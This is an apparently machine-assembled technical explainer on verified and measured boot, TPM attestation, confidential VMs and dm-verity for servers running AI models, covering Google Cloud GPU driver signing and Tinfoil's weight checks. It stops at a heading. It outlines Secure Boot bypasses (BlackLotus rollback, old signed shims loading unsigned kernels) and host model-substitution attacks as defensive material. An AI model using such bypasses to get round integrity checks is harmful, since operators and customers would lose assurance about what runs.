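# Verified Boot and Staged Integrity Checking for Deployed AI Models

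## How each software stage checks the next

In verified boot, a computer starts in stages, and each stage of software checks the next before handing over control. A stage that fails its check does not run. Phones, laptops and servers have long used verified boot to keep altered firmware and operating systems from starting. The stages form a chain of trust, which must begin with a piece of hardware, a first block of code or a key that nothing earlier can check. Engineers call this the root of trust.

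A server that answers requests with an AI model starts like any other server. It then loads drivers for its graphics processors (GPUs) and an inference server, a program such as vLLM or Triton that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. Finally, it loads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine the model's output. Staged integrity checking extends the chain of checks from the firmware through these later pieces. An operator may want this to protect against intruders who swap the model, and a customer may want evidence that the model answering requests is the one an auditor examined.

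Staged checks can support only two claims about a deployed model. Hashes can support the claim that the bytes on the machine are the approved bytes, and signatures can support the claim that they came from a known source. People often confuse these with a third claim, that the model behaves well. The checks give no evidence about behaviour, so an approved file that contains a backdoor passes all of them.

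### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, while changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different-looking one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output (a collision) or to find an input that produces a given output. A hash can therefore serve as a file's fingerprint. Someone who holds a trusted 32-byte hash can check several hundred gigabytes from an untrusted disk by hashing the file and comparing the two hashes. In formulas, H(x) stands for the hash of x, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

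A digital signature is the usual way to deliver the 32 trusted bytes. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes the matching public key, and combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but nobody without the private key can make a signature that passes. A device can therefore carry one public key for years and accept releases made after it left the factory. A passing check shows that someone who held the private key signed exactly these bytes at some point. It does not show whether the signer reviewed them carefully, whether the key has been stolen, or whether the release has a known flaw. An attacker may therefore try rollback, which means returning the device to an older signed version that has such a flaw.

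Hashing a whole file means reading a whole file, which is awkward for a program that needs one piece at a time. A Merkle tree gets round this by hashing the pieces and then hashing the hashes. For a file of four blocks, B1 to B4, the tree looks like this:

```
h1 = H(B1)    h2 = H(B2)    h3 = H(B3)    h4 = H(B4)
h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)            h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root hash = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

The root hash commits to every block beneath it. To check B3, a program that trusts only the root hash needs two helper values, h4 and h12. It hashes B3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root hash. The helper values need no protection, because a false one also leads to a result that doesn't match the root hash. The number of helper values grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks. A file of 128 gigabytes in blocks of 4 kilobytes has about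 33.5 million blocks, and 25 helper values, or 800 bytes, are enough to check any one of them. Linux's dm-verity feature uses such a tree to check disk blocks as programs read them.

### One altered bootloader, two kinds of boot

A chip's root of trust is often a small amount of code in read-only memory, together with a public key, or the hash of one, stored in fuses that the maker can burn only once. In *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On*, a blog post from the interconnect maker Astera Labs, Chhodavdia points out that the harder the first code is to change, the harder its mistakes are to fix. That code therefore needs more scrutiny than the code that runs after it.

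Suppose a server's firmware loads a bootloader, the small program that finds the operating system. The bootloader then loads the kernel, the operating system's core. An attacker with write access to the disk replaces the bootloader with one that loads the genuine kernel and then patches it in memory, so the kernel no longer checks driver signatures.

With verified boot, the firmware hashes the bootloader on the disk and checks the result against the stored signature. If the bootloader has been altered, its hash will have changed, so the check fails and the firmware doesn't run it. The server then either stays down until someone repairs it or fetches a clean copy.

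With measured boot, the firmware also hashes the altered bootloader, but it records the hash in a protected register and then runs the bootloader. The machine starts normally and the bootloader patches the kernel, but by then the attacker can't change the recorded hash. The attack still succeeds if no one checks the machine's recorded hashes, called measurements. However, a remote party may request them before sending the machine a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model. Because the bootloader's measurement doesn't match the reference value, which is the measurement a verifier expects from approved software, the remote party withholds the secret.

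The firmware makes its record before the bootloader runs, so an altered bootloader cannot remove the entry about itself. It can still falsify any later entry, for example by recording the hash of a clean kernel while running a patched one, so a verifier who finds one bad entry has to disregard all the entries after it.

Verified boot acts at once, on the spot, but a customer elsewhere has only the operator's word that it took place. Measured boot gives the customer evidence and stops nothing by itself. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, chose measurement because different remote parties have different requirements, and no single local rule can enforce them all. The two methods are compatible, and a server can use both. (Secure Boot, with capitals, is the name of one particular verified boot feature, that of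 UEFI, the standard firmware interface on PCs and servers.)

Both ideas predate the current generation of AI. In *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996) described AEGIS, a verified boot design for the IBM PC, which they presented at an IEEE security symposium in May 1997. They credited Bennet Yee with first presenting a secure boot process, though his version gave control to a separate cryptographic processor and never reached a prototype. AEGIS divided the machine into levels. Level 0 held a small section of trusted code, with keys and signatures. The levels above it held, in order, the rest of the firmware, the expansion cards, the boot blocks, the operating system and user programs. A level was considered sound only if the level below it was sound and the level itself passed its check. Using benchmark figures for a 90 MHz Pentium, the researchers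 estimated that the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to startup. In *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process*, Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues (1998) reported a prototype on Intel's x86 architecture. Sailer's group at IBM extended measured boot into running Linux systems in 2004. Google brought verified boot to Android phones with version 4.4 in 2013 and began to enforce it strictly with version 7.0 in 2016.

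The question of what to do after a failed check has changed little since AEGIS. Arbaugh and colleagues saw three options. A machine can warn and continue, which may run malicious code. It can refuse to run the component, but then anyone who can corrupt a file can take the machine out of service. Or it can fetch a verified replacement. They chose the third option, with the replacement coming from a card inside the machine or from a trusted host on the network.

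### The extend rule

The protected register in the bootloader example belongs to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that works separately from the main processor. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into such a register. According to Osborn and Challener (2013), it can only send the TPM a hash and have the chip fold that hash into what the register already holds:

new register = H(old register ‖ H(stage))

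The register starts at zero when the machine starts. For a bootloader, a kernel and a GPU driver, in that order, it takes these values:

```
R0 = 0
R1 = H(R0 ‖ H(bootloader))
R2 = H(R1 ‖ H(kernel))
R3 = H(R2 ‖ H(driver))
```

An attacker might try to leave out the kernel's entry and still end at R3. Without that entry, the register ends at H(R1 ‖ H(driver)), while R3 is H(R2 ‖ H(driver)). Unless the attacker has found a collision, these values match only if R1 equals R2. Since R2 is H(R1 ‖ H(kernel)), R1 would have to equal H(R1 ‖ H(kernel)), and nobody knows how to find inputs for which this holds.

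Changing the order fails in a similar way. If the driver goes into the register before the kernel, the final value is H(H(R1 ‖ H(driver)) ‖ H(kernel)). This equals R3 only if the second halves of the inputs match, which means that H(kernel) = H(driver), so the kernel and the driver are the same file.

The altered bootloader leaves a different value in place of R1. Its author can add any number of further entries, but to get the register to R3 they would need a hash that combines with the current value to give exactly R3, which amounts to inverting the hash function. Sailer and colleagues used SHA-1, which produces 160-bit hashes; TPMs now usually use SHA-256.

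From a register value alone, a verifier can tell only whether it matches the expected value. The machine therefore keeps a log of the individual hashes, which can sit in ordinary memory. The verifier applies the extend rule to the logged hashes and compares the result with the register, which reveals any edit to the log. The logs are manageable in size, with no more than about 500 entries on a Linux workstation and about 250 on a typical web server in the IBM experiments.

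Restarting the machine resets the registers to zero, and the firmware then begins measuring again from the start. A restart alone therefore does not let an attacker forge a clean record, but it can hide an intrusion that happens between two checks. A server can pass one check, be compromised, restart clean and pass the next. Sailer's group proposed that each boot should raise a TPM counter that can never decrease, and that the kernel should record the counter's value in the log, to reveal any restart between two checks.

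### Attestation, confidential VMs and transparency logs

Attestation reports these measurements to a verifier outside the machine. In the protocol that Sailer's group used, the verifier first sends an unpredictable random number. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, and the machine returns the signed statement with the log. The verifier checks the certificate that ties the signing key to a particular TPM, then the signature, and then the random number, which would be wrong if someone had replayed an old response. Finally, it compares each log entry with the reference values.

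What a verifier learns from a measurement depends heavily on where the reference values come from. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields identical bytes, a verifier can compute the values independently. For proprietary software, the supplier provides them, and Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that the verifier then learns only that something with a certain hash is running. Even when everything is public, a measurement is "identity, not behavior" (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). The word "attestation" can mislead here. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, none of which a hardware-signed list of hashes provides.

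Attestation is also a main feature of confidential VMs. A virtual machine (VM) is a computer that exists in software on a larger host, and the program that runs it, the hypervisor, can normally read and change everything in its memory. In a confidential VM, the processor shields that memory from the host. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. With SEV-SNP, as Asad and colleagues explain, the hypervisor never has the key that encrypts the memory, the hardware detects tampering, and a small security processor on the chip hashes the VM's initial image and signs the attestation report. The host can still switch the VM off. The customer also has to trust AMD, and trust whoever houses the hardware to leave the running chip physically alone.

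The hash of the initial image covers nothing loaded after the start. Imamura describes the usual supplement, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a kernel feature that grew out of the IBM work. Following a policy, IMA hashes files as software in the VM opens them and extends the results into a register that neither the guest system nor the hypervisor can rewrite.

A supplier who gives out reference values privately could give one customer values for a special build. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only record of releases and their measurements, makes the supplier show everyone the same values. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a design for relays that pass requests to language models. Each client rebuilds the relay's program from source and accepts a measurement only if it matches the rebuild and appears in the log. The check fails if somebody has split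 the log into two versions or rolled it back. A supplier can still publish bad code, but outsiders have a chance to find it if some of them read the source.

### The stages around a deployed model

Between power-on and the first answer, a model server goes through roughly the following stages.

| Stage | What it does | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Board firmware | Starts the processor and memory and finds the boot disk | Run beneath everything else and survive a reinstallation of the operating system |
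| Bootloader | Finds and starts the kernel | Patch the kernel as it loads |
| Kernel | Controls memory, files and devices | Disable later checks and read any program's memory |
| GPU firmware and driver | Let programs use the GPU | Read or change weights and answers on the GPU |
| Inference server | Loads the model and answers requests | Copy prompts to an outsider or load other weights |
| Libraries and plugins | Supply parts of the inference server | Anything the inference server can do, since they run inside it |
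| Weights, with tokenizer and settings | Determine the answers; the tokenizer turns text into numbers and back | Change all answers, or only the answers to certain prompts |
| Adapters | Add a small set of extra weights to a base model | Change the model's behaviour while the base file stays intact |

A real machine has more parts than this. Chhodavdia counts network cards, storage devices and the chips that connect GPUs to one another among the components that can carry firmware. He also warns that many manufacturers sign the firmware but not the configuration files, manifests or recovery images, so an attacker can change how a device behaves without touching the signed part. Similarly, signing only a model's weights leaves the tokenizer and settings unprotected, and a changed tokenizer can spoil the output even when the weights are genuine.

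### Who might tamper

The simplest attacker can only write to storage. *AttestLLM* (2025), a system for language models that run on users' own devices, includes in its threat model an attacker who alters the stored weights before the model runs. Hashing the weights at load time is a good defense if the attacker cannot also change the reference value and the program uses the same bytes it hashed. If the program hashes the file and then reads it from disk again, the attacker can change it between the two reads.

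An administrator has a legitimate login and may not need to alter any file to change how a server behaves. Sailer and colleagues give the example of the Apache web server, which has a command-line option to load a different configuration file. The approved file can stay unchanged on disk, with the right hash, while the server uses another one. An inference server is open to the same attack if its start command names the folder with the weights. To a customer, the administrator may be the whole company that runs the service. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) considers an operator that tells a reviewer it runs a particular audited model but silently runs a different one. The service's own records can be complete and correctly signed but still come from the software under suspicion.

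Confidential VMs are designed for the case where the hypervisor beneath the customer's VM is controlled by an attacker, who may be the cloud company, one dishonest employee, or an intruder who has taken over the host. On an ordinary VM, this attacker can copy the weights out of memory or modify code while it runs. Checks inside the VM can't be relied on to detect this, because the attacker can modify them too.

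The supplier is the hardest to guard against, since its altered software arrives with a valid signature and matching reference values. Public source, reproducible builds and transparency logs help if the supplier is willing to publish. If not, Imamura proposes running automated audits of the source code inside attested hardware and publishing only the verdicts, tied to the hash of the code. He tested this by running a security scanner on a Python script. A developer could still run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so he recommends that the customer specify which audits to run. The method also accepts model weights, though fewer audits apply to them.

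### Where an ordinary boot chain ends

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that standardised the TPM, originally defined measured boot only as far as the bootstrap loader. The IBM work extended it to kernel modules, programs and libraries, but relied on the kernel detecting when code loads. The kernel detects a program by a flag, set when the program's file is loaded into memory, that marks it as executable. It does not detect a script this way, because the interpreter reads the script like any other file, so the IBM group had to handle scripts separately. Model weights are also read as data. Well after the boot has finished, an ordinary program opens some very large files and copies them to the GPU, and the kernel does not detect this as loading code.

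In principle, the chain can extend further. An IMA policy can cover data files if someone writes it to do so and keeps a reference value for every approved model. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) places the application and all its dependencies in a read-only image that the boot process measures along with the kernel. Replacing a program therefore changes the measurement, even if the new program reports the old name. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base weights and the adapter once, at startup, and refers to that hash in all later attestations so that a verifier can tell which model they concern. The hash does not reflect later changes to the weights in memory, so this approach also needs hardware that protects the memory.

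Sokolov tested the general idea on a small scale, with one TPM register reserved for the model. When he extended a different hash into that register to represent a swapped model, the verifier reported a mismatch. When he replayed an old signed statement, it failed the freshness check. The TPM was a software emulator and the "model" was a placeholder hash, so the experiment shows that the protocol works but gives no assurance about real hardware. He adds that a model version can be attested only if someone measures the model, which not all deployments do. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), cloud customers tend to receive evidence about the platform and the launch of the VM, but little or none about the code that then runs inside it. A customer can therefore hold a valid attestation, with every boot measurement correct, from a server that then loaded the wrong model.

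## GPU drivers under Secure Boot on Google Cloud

Google Cloud's procedure for setting up virtual machines with GPUs extends verified boot from the firmware to the GPU driver. It relies on Secure Boot, which works much as it does on a physical server because Google supplies each virtual machine with UEFI firmware in software. Secure Boot is part of Shielded VM, Google's set of startup protections. It costs nothing extra but is off by default, as Google's Strzelczyk and Eidelman (2025) note in *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads*.

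### The four key databases

UEFI firmware stores four sets of keys and hashes, which together determine which bootloaders may run.

| Database | What it holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One key at the top of the hierarchy | Authorises changes to the key-exchange keys |
| Key-exchange keys (KEK) | Keys of those who maintain the two lists | Authorise changes to the allowed and revoked lists |
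| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes | Lets a matching bootloader run |
| Revoked list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes | Blocks a matching bootloader, even if db allows it |

According to the firmware security company Eclypsium, the platform key on a physical machine belongs to the hardware maker, such as Dell or Lenovo. The default platform key on Google Cloud belongs to Compute Engine, the virtual machine service. Google Cloud's *Update KEK and db certificates* describes a key-exchange key update that Google signed with this default platform key.

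Most manufacturers also put Microsoft's certificates into db. The security company ESET concludes that Microsoft effectively decides what may start on most UEFI machines. Microsoft signs its Windows bootloader under one certificate and other suppliers' bootloaders under another.

Linux distributions update their bootloaders too often to send every version to Microsoft, so they send it a small first-stage bootloader, called a shim, which contains the distribution's own certificate. The firmware checks the shim against db and dbx. The shim then uses the distribution's certificate to check the main bootloader, usually GRUB 2, which checks the kernel. A machine's owner can add certificates to the Machine Owner Keys (MOK), a separate list that the shim also uses.

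### Why the kernel refuses the GPU driver

Linux loads most drivers as modules, which are files of code that the kernel adds to itself while running. A module runs with the kernel's full privileges, so a malicious one could undo every earlier check. When Secure Boot is on, the kernels of major distributions therefore load a module only if its signature matches a certificate they already trust.

The distribution's own modules pass this check because its build system signs them. Third parties cannot sign modules with the same key. Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Google Cloud with Secure Boot* explains that the private key is obsolete once the kernel build ends, and that third-party modules need a certificate from db or the MOK list.

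NVIDIA's driver usually comes from outside the distribution. Its installer often compiles the module on the server for the kernel running there, and the compiled module has no signature that the kernel accepts. The kernel then won't load it, even if the source code is exactly what NVIDIA released. A kernel update brings the problem back, because a tool called DKMS recompiles the module. *Fedora 43/42/41 Secure Boot*, a personal guide published by If Not True Then False, warns of a black screen if nobody has arranged for the new module to be signed.

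A GPU server is of little use without its driver, and when Secure Boot blocks the driver, turning Secure Boot off clears the error immediately. Some organisations don't allow this. *Signed NVIDIA drivers for Debian*, by leesmith, describes one that required Secure Boot on every machine and so could not install the NVIDIA driver on its Debian image. Operators also disable Secure Boot in response to other boot failures. In the forum thread *Secure boot related issue after dnf upgrade*, a routine upgrade left a Google Cloud machine unable to start, with the message "bad shim signature", and its operator first tried disabling Secure Boot. Such posts don't show how common the practice is, but Secure Boot is off by default on Google Cloud.

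### Google's remedy, step by step

The remedy is for the operator to sign the driver and to make the firmware accept the operator's certificate. Google Cloud's *Install GPU drivers* sets out the manual procedure:

1. **Make a key.** The operator generates a 2,048-bit RSA private key and a matching certificate. Google's sample command makes the certificate valid for 36,500 days, or about a century.
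2. **Sign the driver.** The operator starts a temporary virtual machine with Secure Boot off, copies the key pair to it and runs Google's installation script, which installs the driver and signs its modules. This machine needs no GPU. Afterwards the operator destroys the copied keys with a tool that overwrites them, and shuts the machine down.
3. **Put the certificate in the machine image.** The operator turns the disk into an image and attaches a new db to it. This db contains the operator's certificate and four of Microsoft's, two from 2011 and two from 2023.
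4. **Boot.** The operator starts a GPU machine from the image with Secure Boot on.
5. **Confirm.** The command `mokutil --sb-state` shows whether Secure Boot is on, and `nvidia-smi` prints the GPU's details if the driver has loaded. The operator needs both, since `nvidia-smi` works just as well with Secure Boot off.

If the third step left out Microsoft's certificates, the machine would not start. A custom db completely replaces the default one, so the firmware would have no certificate to verify the shim's signature with.

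Google's script can complete the whole process in about 20 minutes. On some Ubuntu versions, the operator can skip the signing and install NVIDIA modules that already have Ubuntu's signature. NVIDIA's *Installing Precompiled and Canonical Signed Drivers on Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04* describes the same method for clusters of GPU servers.

With the self-signing procedure, a passing check shows that the driver came from the operator but gives no direct evidence that it came from NVIDIA. If malware on the temporary machine alters the driver before the script signs it, every server started from the image will accept the altered copy. Because the firmware uses db to check bootloaders, a thief who has the private key can sign a bootloader as well as a driver. Google advises against storing the key unencrypted.

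If the private key is kept out of the image, a server cannot sign a driver that it recompiles after a kernel update, so the operator has to build a new image. The Fedora guide instead leaves the key on the machine, where DKMS can sign each new module automatically. However, an intruder with administrator rights can then use the key to sign a malicious module.

### What Shielded VM monitoring adds

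As Strzelczyk and Eidelman explain, Shielded VM also gives each machine a virtual TPM, which Google runs in software, for measured boot. Integrity monitoring compares the measurements with a baseline from the machine's first start and reports any difference. It can reveal a change that Secure Boot permits, such as replacing one validly signed bootloader with another. But if someone altered the image before the first start, the baseline includes the alteration.

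A customer in the forum thread *Are GCE VMs with Secure Boot off but vTPM enabled affected* describes a fleet of Linux machines with the virtual TPM and integrity monitoring enabled but Secure Boot disabled, which gives them measured boot without verified boot.

Strzelczyk and Eidelman also claim that Shielded VM is the only major cloud product of its kind that can track changes "beyond initial boot" without separate tools. This is Google's own comparison. They describe measurements of boot components, so the claim is weak evidence that monitoring would detect a change to the inference server.

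### Libraries, containers and the inference server

The signature checks end with the kernel and its modules. Google's script can also install CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for running programs on GPUs, but CUDA's libraries are ordinary files, and the kernel doesn't check them for signatures. Nor does it check container images, the inference server or the plugins that the server loads. Suppose an intruder with administrator rights replaces a CUDA library with one that copies customers' prompts. After a restart, Secure Boot is still on, the driver's signature is still valid and both of Google's confirmation commands give the right output. (Whether the GPU itself runs genuine firmware is a separate matter, which GPU attestation addresses.)

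Linux can extend the checks to files if the operator configures the appraisal mode of IMA, the kernel feature that records file hashes. The operator signs each file in advance and stores the signature in the file's extended attributes, a small area for metadata. When a program opens or runs the file, the kernel hashes the contents, checks the signature and refuses access if the check fails.

Linux's built-in appraisal policy covers files owned by the administrator account, so an inference server installed under an ordinary account needs extra rules. The operator also has to re-sign the files after each update and make sure packaging them into a container image preserves the signatures.

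IMA normally hashes a whole file before its first use, which takes 70 seconds for 140 gigabytes of model weights at 2 gigabytes a second. fs-verity, a feature of several Linux file systems, avoids this wait by making the file read-only and applying dm-verity's block-by-block check to it. If a block has changed, the read fails.

fs-verity alone cannot distinguish an approved file from an unapproved one, because an attacker who can replace the file can also build a new Merkle tree over the replacement. Trusted software must therefore compare the file's fs-verity hash with an approved value. IMA appraisal can do this by checking a signature over that hash.

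### BlackLotus and the limits of revocation

Everything above the firmware depends on the bootloader, and a bootloader can have a valid signature and a known flaw. BlackLotus, which ESET analysed in 2023, is a bootkit, malware that takes control before the operating system starts. It used a genuine Windows boot manager with a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed in newer versions. An attacker with administrator rights copied the old version onto the machine and restarted it. The old boot manager had a valid signature and no entry in dbx, so the firmware ran it, and the bootkit exploited the flaw to run unsigned code. This is a rollback attack, and it could succeed even if the victim had installed every ordinary update.

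Adding the old boot managers to dbx closes the gap but can stop legitimate machines from starting. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* covers a related bypass. Windows updates have included the mitigations since July 2024, but Microsoft does not enable them by default because revocation can cause problems for some boot configurations.

Firmware also has limited space for revocations, typically 32 kilobytes. According to ESET, the response to BootHole, a GRUB 2 flaw from 2020, added 150 hashes and three certificates, which used about a third of that space. Shims from version 15.3 onwards therefore also support revocation by version. Each component carries a generation number, and the shim blocks any component whose number is below a set minimum.

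An attacker can get round this with a shim from before the change. In February 2026 ESET reported 11 such shims, all signed by Microsoft and at version 0.9 or older. One, from Oracle Linux, accepts an old copy of GRUB 2 in which a single command loads an unsigned kernel. The attack works on any UEFI machine that accepts Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party bootloaders, whatever operating system it runs. Microsoft revoked the 11 shims on 9 June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* notes that others may remain, since public records of shim submissions go back only to 2017.

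Google's procedure for GPU drivers adds the same 2011 certificate to db, so a server built this way is protected from the old shims only if its dbx is up to date.

### The 2026 certificate expiry

The 2011 certificate for third-party bootloaders expired on 27 June 2026, but this did not disable the old shims. ESET and AlmaLinux's *UEFI Secure Boot* both explain that firmware ignores expiry dates when it checks a bootloader. Microsoft's 2011 key-exchange certificate expired on 24 June, and its certificate for the Windows bootloader expired on 19 October.

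Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported on 24 October that machines without the 2023 replacement certificates still boot but no longer receive boot patches. WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) gave a similar account a week later. Both are small outlets, but their accounts match Microsoft's February prediction, when Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) described a "degraded security state" in which the machine works normally but gets no new boot-level protections. The main harm so far is therefore to revocation, since a machine without the new certificates may also miss the next dbx entries.

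Linux servers could still fail to start later if an update installs a shim signed only under the 2023 certificate, because firmware without that certificate won't load it. Google Cloud expects no immediate failures, because distributions plan to sign shims under both certificates for the foreseeable future. However, AlmaLinux points out that Microsoft can't sign anything new under an expired certificate. Servers without the 2023 certificate may therefore be safe only as long as distributions keep using shims that Microsoft signed before the end of June.

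Google has included the 2023 certificates by default in machines created since 7 November 2025, but an image with a custom db, such as one built for self-signed GPU drivers, doesn't get the defaults. An operator who built such an image with only the 2011 certificates has to add the new ones.

Changing the certificates also changes a TPM register that records the Secure Boot configuration. Some operators have the TPM release a disk's decryption key only when that register holds an expected value. Unless they prepare for the change, the server will stop during its next boot and prompt for a recovery key. If a machine fails to boot because of the certificates, Google suggests, among other options, temporarily disabling Secure Boot, installing the updates and turning Secure Boot back on.

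### What ETSI requires of AI platforms

On 2 June 2026, the European standards body ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms that train and run AI models. The specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), applies to data centres and edge computing. It requires ("shall") a secure boot mechanism, such as a TPM with integrity measurement and remote attestation, but only recommends ("should") that platforms support checking a model's integrity before inference. A server with Secure Boot and a signed driver could therefore meet the secure boot requirement and still load unchecked weights.

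An annex describes a fuller design in which the host processor and each AI accelerator have their own protected first boot code, and a separate module uses hashes and signatures to protect applications and AI assets, including models. That module would cover the libraries, inference server and weights that Google's procedure leaves unchecked. However, the annex is informative, so a platform can comply without following it.

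## Tinfoil's model server, from firmware to weights

Tinfoil sells access to AI models running in confidential VMs and continues the checks past the GPU driver to the weights. It publishes the source code of every component it considers critical to security, so outsiders can trace a server's entire startup. However, the description of the design and the benchmarks of the weight checks still come mostly from Tinfoil itself.

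Tinfoil (2026) points out in a blog post that an ordinary attestation report doesn't cover the weights, which the inference server reads after launch from a disk the host controls. The report would be the same whether the server loaded the published weights or a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory and may give worse answers.

### Measuring the check as well as the root hash

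Tinfoil measures the root hash of the approved weights and the kernel code that will check every disk read against that hash, both of which are already present at launch. The measurement must cover both, because an unmeasured kernel might never check the data against the hash, and a measured kernel that takes its root hash from the host will accept any model the host supplies. When it does, a client can tell that the weight volume will yield only the approved data before the server has read any of it.

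Linux's dm-verity checks each block against the root hash, and the inference server gets a read error if a block doesn't match. The server needs no changes for this, so Tinfoil can run the standard version of vLLM.

The protection dm-verity provides also depends on its settings. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes one option that makes the kernel log a corrupted block but return it anyway, and another that makes it check each block only on the first read. The second option saves work, but a hostile host could supply the genuine block on the first read and an altered one later. A client therefore needs evidence about these settings, so they have to come from measured software or a measured file.

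Confidential computing projects already used dm-verity for operating systems. Microsoft explains that without it, the host or storage provider could alter the system image used for confidential containers. Tinfoil recognized that model weights resemble a system image, since both are large and neither changes while in use.

### Packing a model so that others can check it

Tinfoil prepares the weights with a tool called Modelwrap. It downloads one exact version (a commit) of a model from Hugging Face, the public model-sharing site, and compares the files with the site's checksums. It then packs them into EROFS, a read-only Linux file system, builds a Merkle tree over the result and outputs the root hash. The tree covers the whole package, so the check fails if the weights, the tokenizer or a settings file in it has changed.

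Anyone who repeats these steps should get the same root hash, but only if the packed bytes are identical. A different version of the file-system tool might arrange the same files differently, so Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the open-source release of the packing tool, packs them in a container with fixed tool versions. Tinfoil also numbers its packing formats so that someone checking an old package can use the right format.

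A company can pack a private model in the same way. Its customers can then confirm that they are still getting the same model by checking that the root hash hasn't changed. But they can't rebuild the package, so they can't tell from the root hash which model it is.

If the company also wants to hide the weights from Tinfoil, it can encrypt the package and give the key only to a confidential VM whose attestation it has checked. The package still needs its Merkle tree, because Modelwrap's cipher, AES-XTS, conceals data but doesn't detect changes to it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes joint work with Tinfoil on a similar arrangement that uses encrypted container images. The model's owner verifies the machine before releasing the key, and the user verifies it before sending any data.

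### From the firmware to the inference server

The first code to run in the VM is OVMF, open-source UEFI firmware for virtual machines. Tinfoil uses a fixed version of OVMF, and the processor includes it in the launch measurement. On many confidential VMs the measurement covers only this firmware, but Tinfoil's also covers the kernel, the initrd (a small set of files and programs that the kernel uses early in startup) and the kernel command line, which passes settings to the kernel.

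The command line connects the launch measurement to the later stages. As Tinfoil explains in its architecture documentation, it contains the SHA-256 hash of a file called `tinfoil-config.yml`. This file specifies the version of the VM image, the container images to run, the resources to allocate and the root hash of the model. During startup, the boot code hashes the copy of the file on the disk and compares the result with the hash on the command line. (In its blog post, Tinfoil puts the root hash itself on the command line. Either way, a different root hash produces a different launch measurement.)

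The boot code then mounts the weights as a read-only volume under dm-verity, using the root hash from the configuration file. It also checks each GPU's attestation and aborts the boot if a check fails. Finally, it starts the inference server in its container and a reverse proxy, which receives customers' encrypted connections and passes on their requests.

The configuration file also contains the inference server's start command. An administrator who edited that command to point vLLM at another folder or shorten the model's context window would change the file and therefore the launch measurement.

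The whole chain of commitments looks like this:

```
launch measurement   covers     kernel command line
kernel command line  contains   H(tinfoil-config.yml)
tinfoil-config.yml   contains   root hash of the weights
root hash            covers     every block of the weights
```

The host could try to substitute another model. It controls the disk and what gets launched, so it can try changing more and more of the chain.

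| What the host changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Some blocks of the weights | dm-verity returns a read error |
| The weights and their Merkle tree | The new tree doesn't match the root hash in the configuration file, so reads fail |
| The configuration file as well | The file's hash doesn't match the command line, so the boot check fails |
| The command line as well | The launch measurement changes, so the client refuses to connect |
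| The kernel, to remove the checks | The launch measurement changes, so the client refuses to connect |

Tinfoil itself could also put the other model's root hash in the configuration file and publish a new release with matching reference values. All the checks in the table would then pass, but Tinfoil would have to record the release in a public transparency log.

### The Merkle tree for 140 gigabytes

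Tinfoil's example uses 140 gigabytes of weights and dm-verity's usual block size of 4,096 bytes, which gives about 34.2 million blocks.

Instead of two hashes per node, dm-verity combines as many as fit in one block. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so each node holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes. Dividing by 128 and rounding up at each level gives the size of the tree:

```
data blocks                   34,179,688
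level 1:  34,179,688 / 128  =    267,029 nodes
level 2:     267,029 / 128  =      2,087 nodes
level 3:       2,087 / 128  =         17 nodes
level 4:          17 / 128  =          1 node
total                            269,134 nodes
```

The root hash is the hash of the single node at level 4. At 4,096 bytes each, the 269,134 nodes take up about 1.1 gigabytes, or 0.8% of the 140 gigabytes of weights. Tinfoil reports the same percentage from its benchmarks. The percentage hardly changes with model size, because each level is 128 times smaller than the one below it and the lowest level makes up nearly all of the tree. For the same weights, a tree with two hashes per node would need 26 levels and about twice the storage.

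To check one block, the kernel works up through the four levels to the root hash. Reading a large file in order needs far fewer than four extra hashes per block, because 128 neighbouring blocks share a level 1 node and the kernel can keep checked nodes in memory.

dm-verity also adds a fixed string, called a salt, to the data before computing each hash. The salt, the block size and the length of the data are normally stored in a header on the disk, where a hostile host could change them. The kernel code doesn't read this header, and the Linux kernel documentation leaves verifying it to other software. The alternative is to omit the header and pass the settings through a verified command line.

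Modelwrap ignores the header. It derives the salt from the model's name and commit, takes the length of the data from the measured configuration and fixes the remaining settings in its own code. This precaution matters in confidential VMs because their hosts can write to the disks. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reported flaws in several systems that relied on LUKS2, a disk encryption format originally designed for ordinary PCs and servers. An attacker needed write access to the encrypted disk, and Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws.

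### What the checks cost

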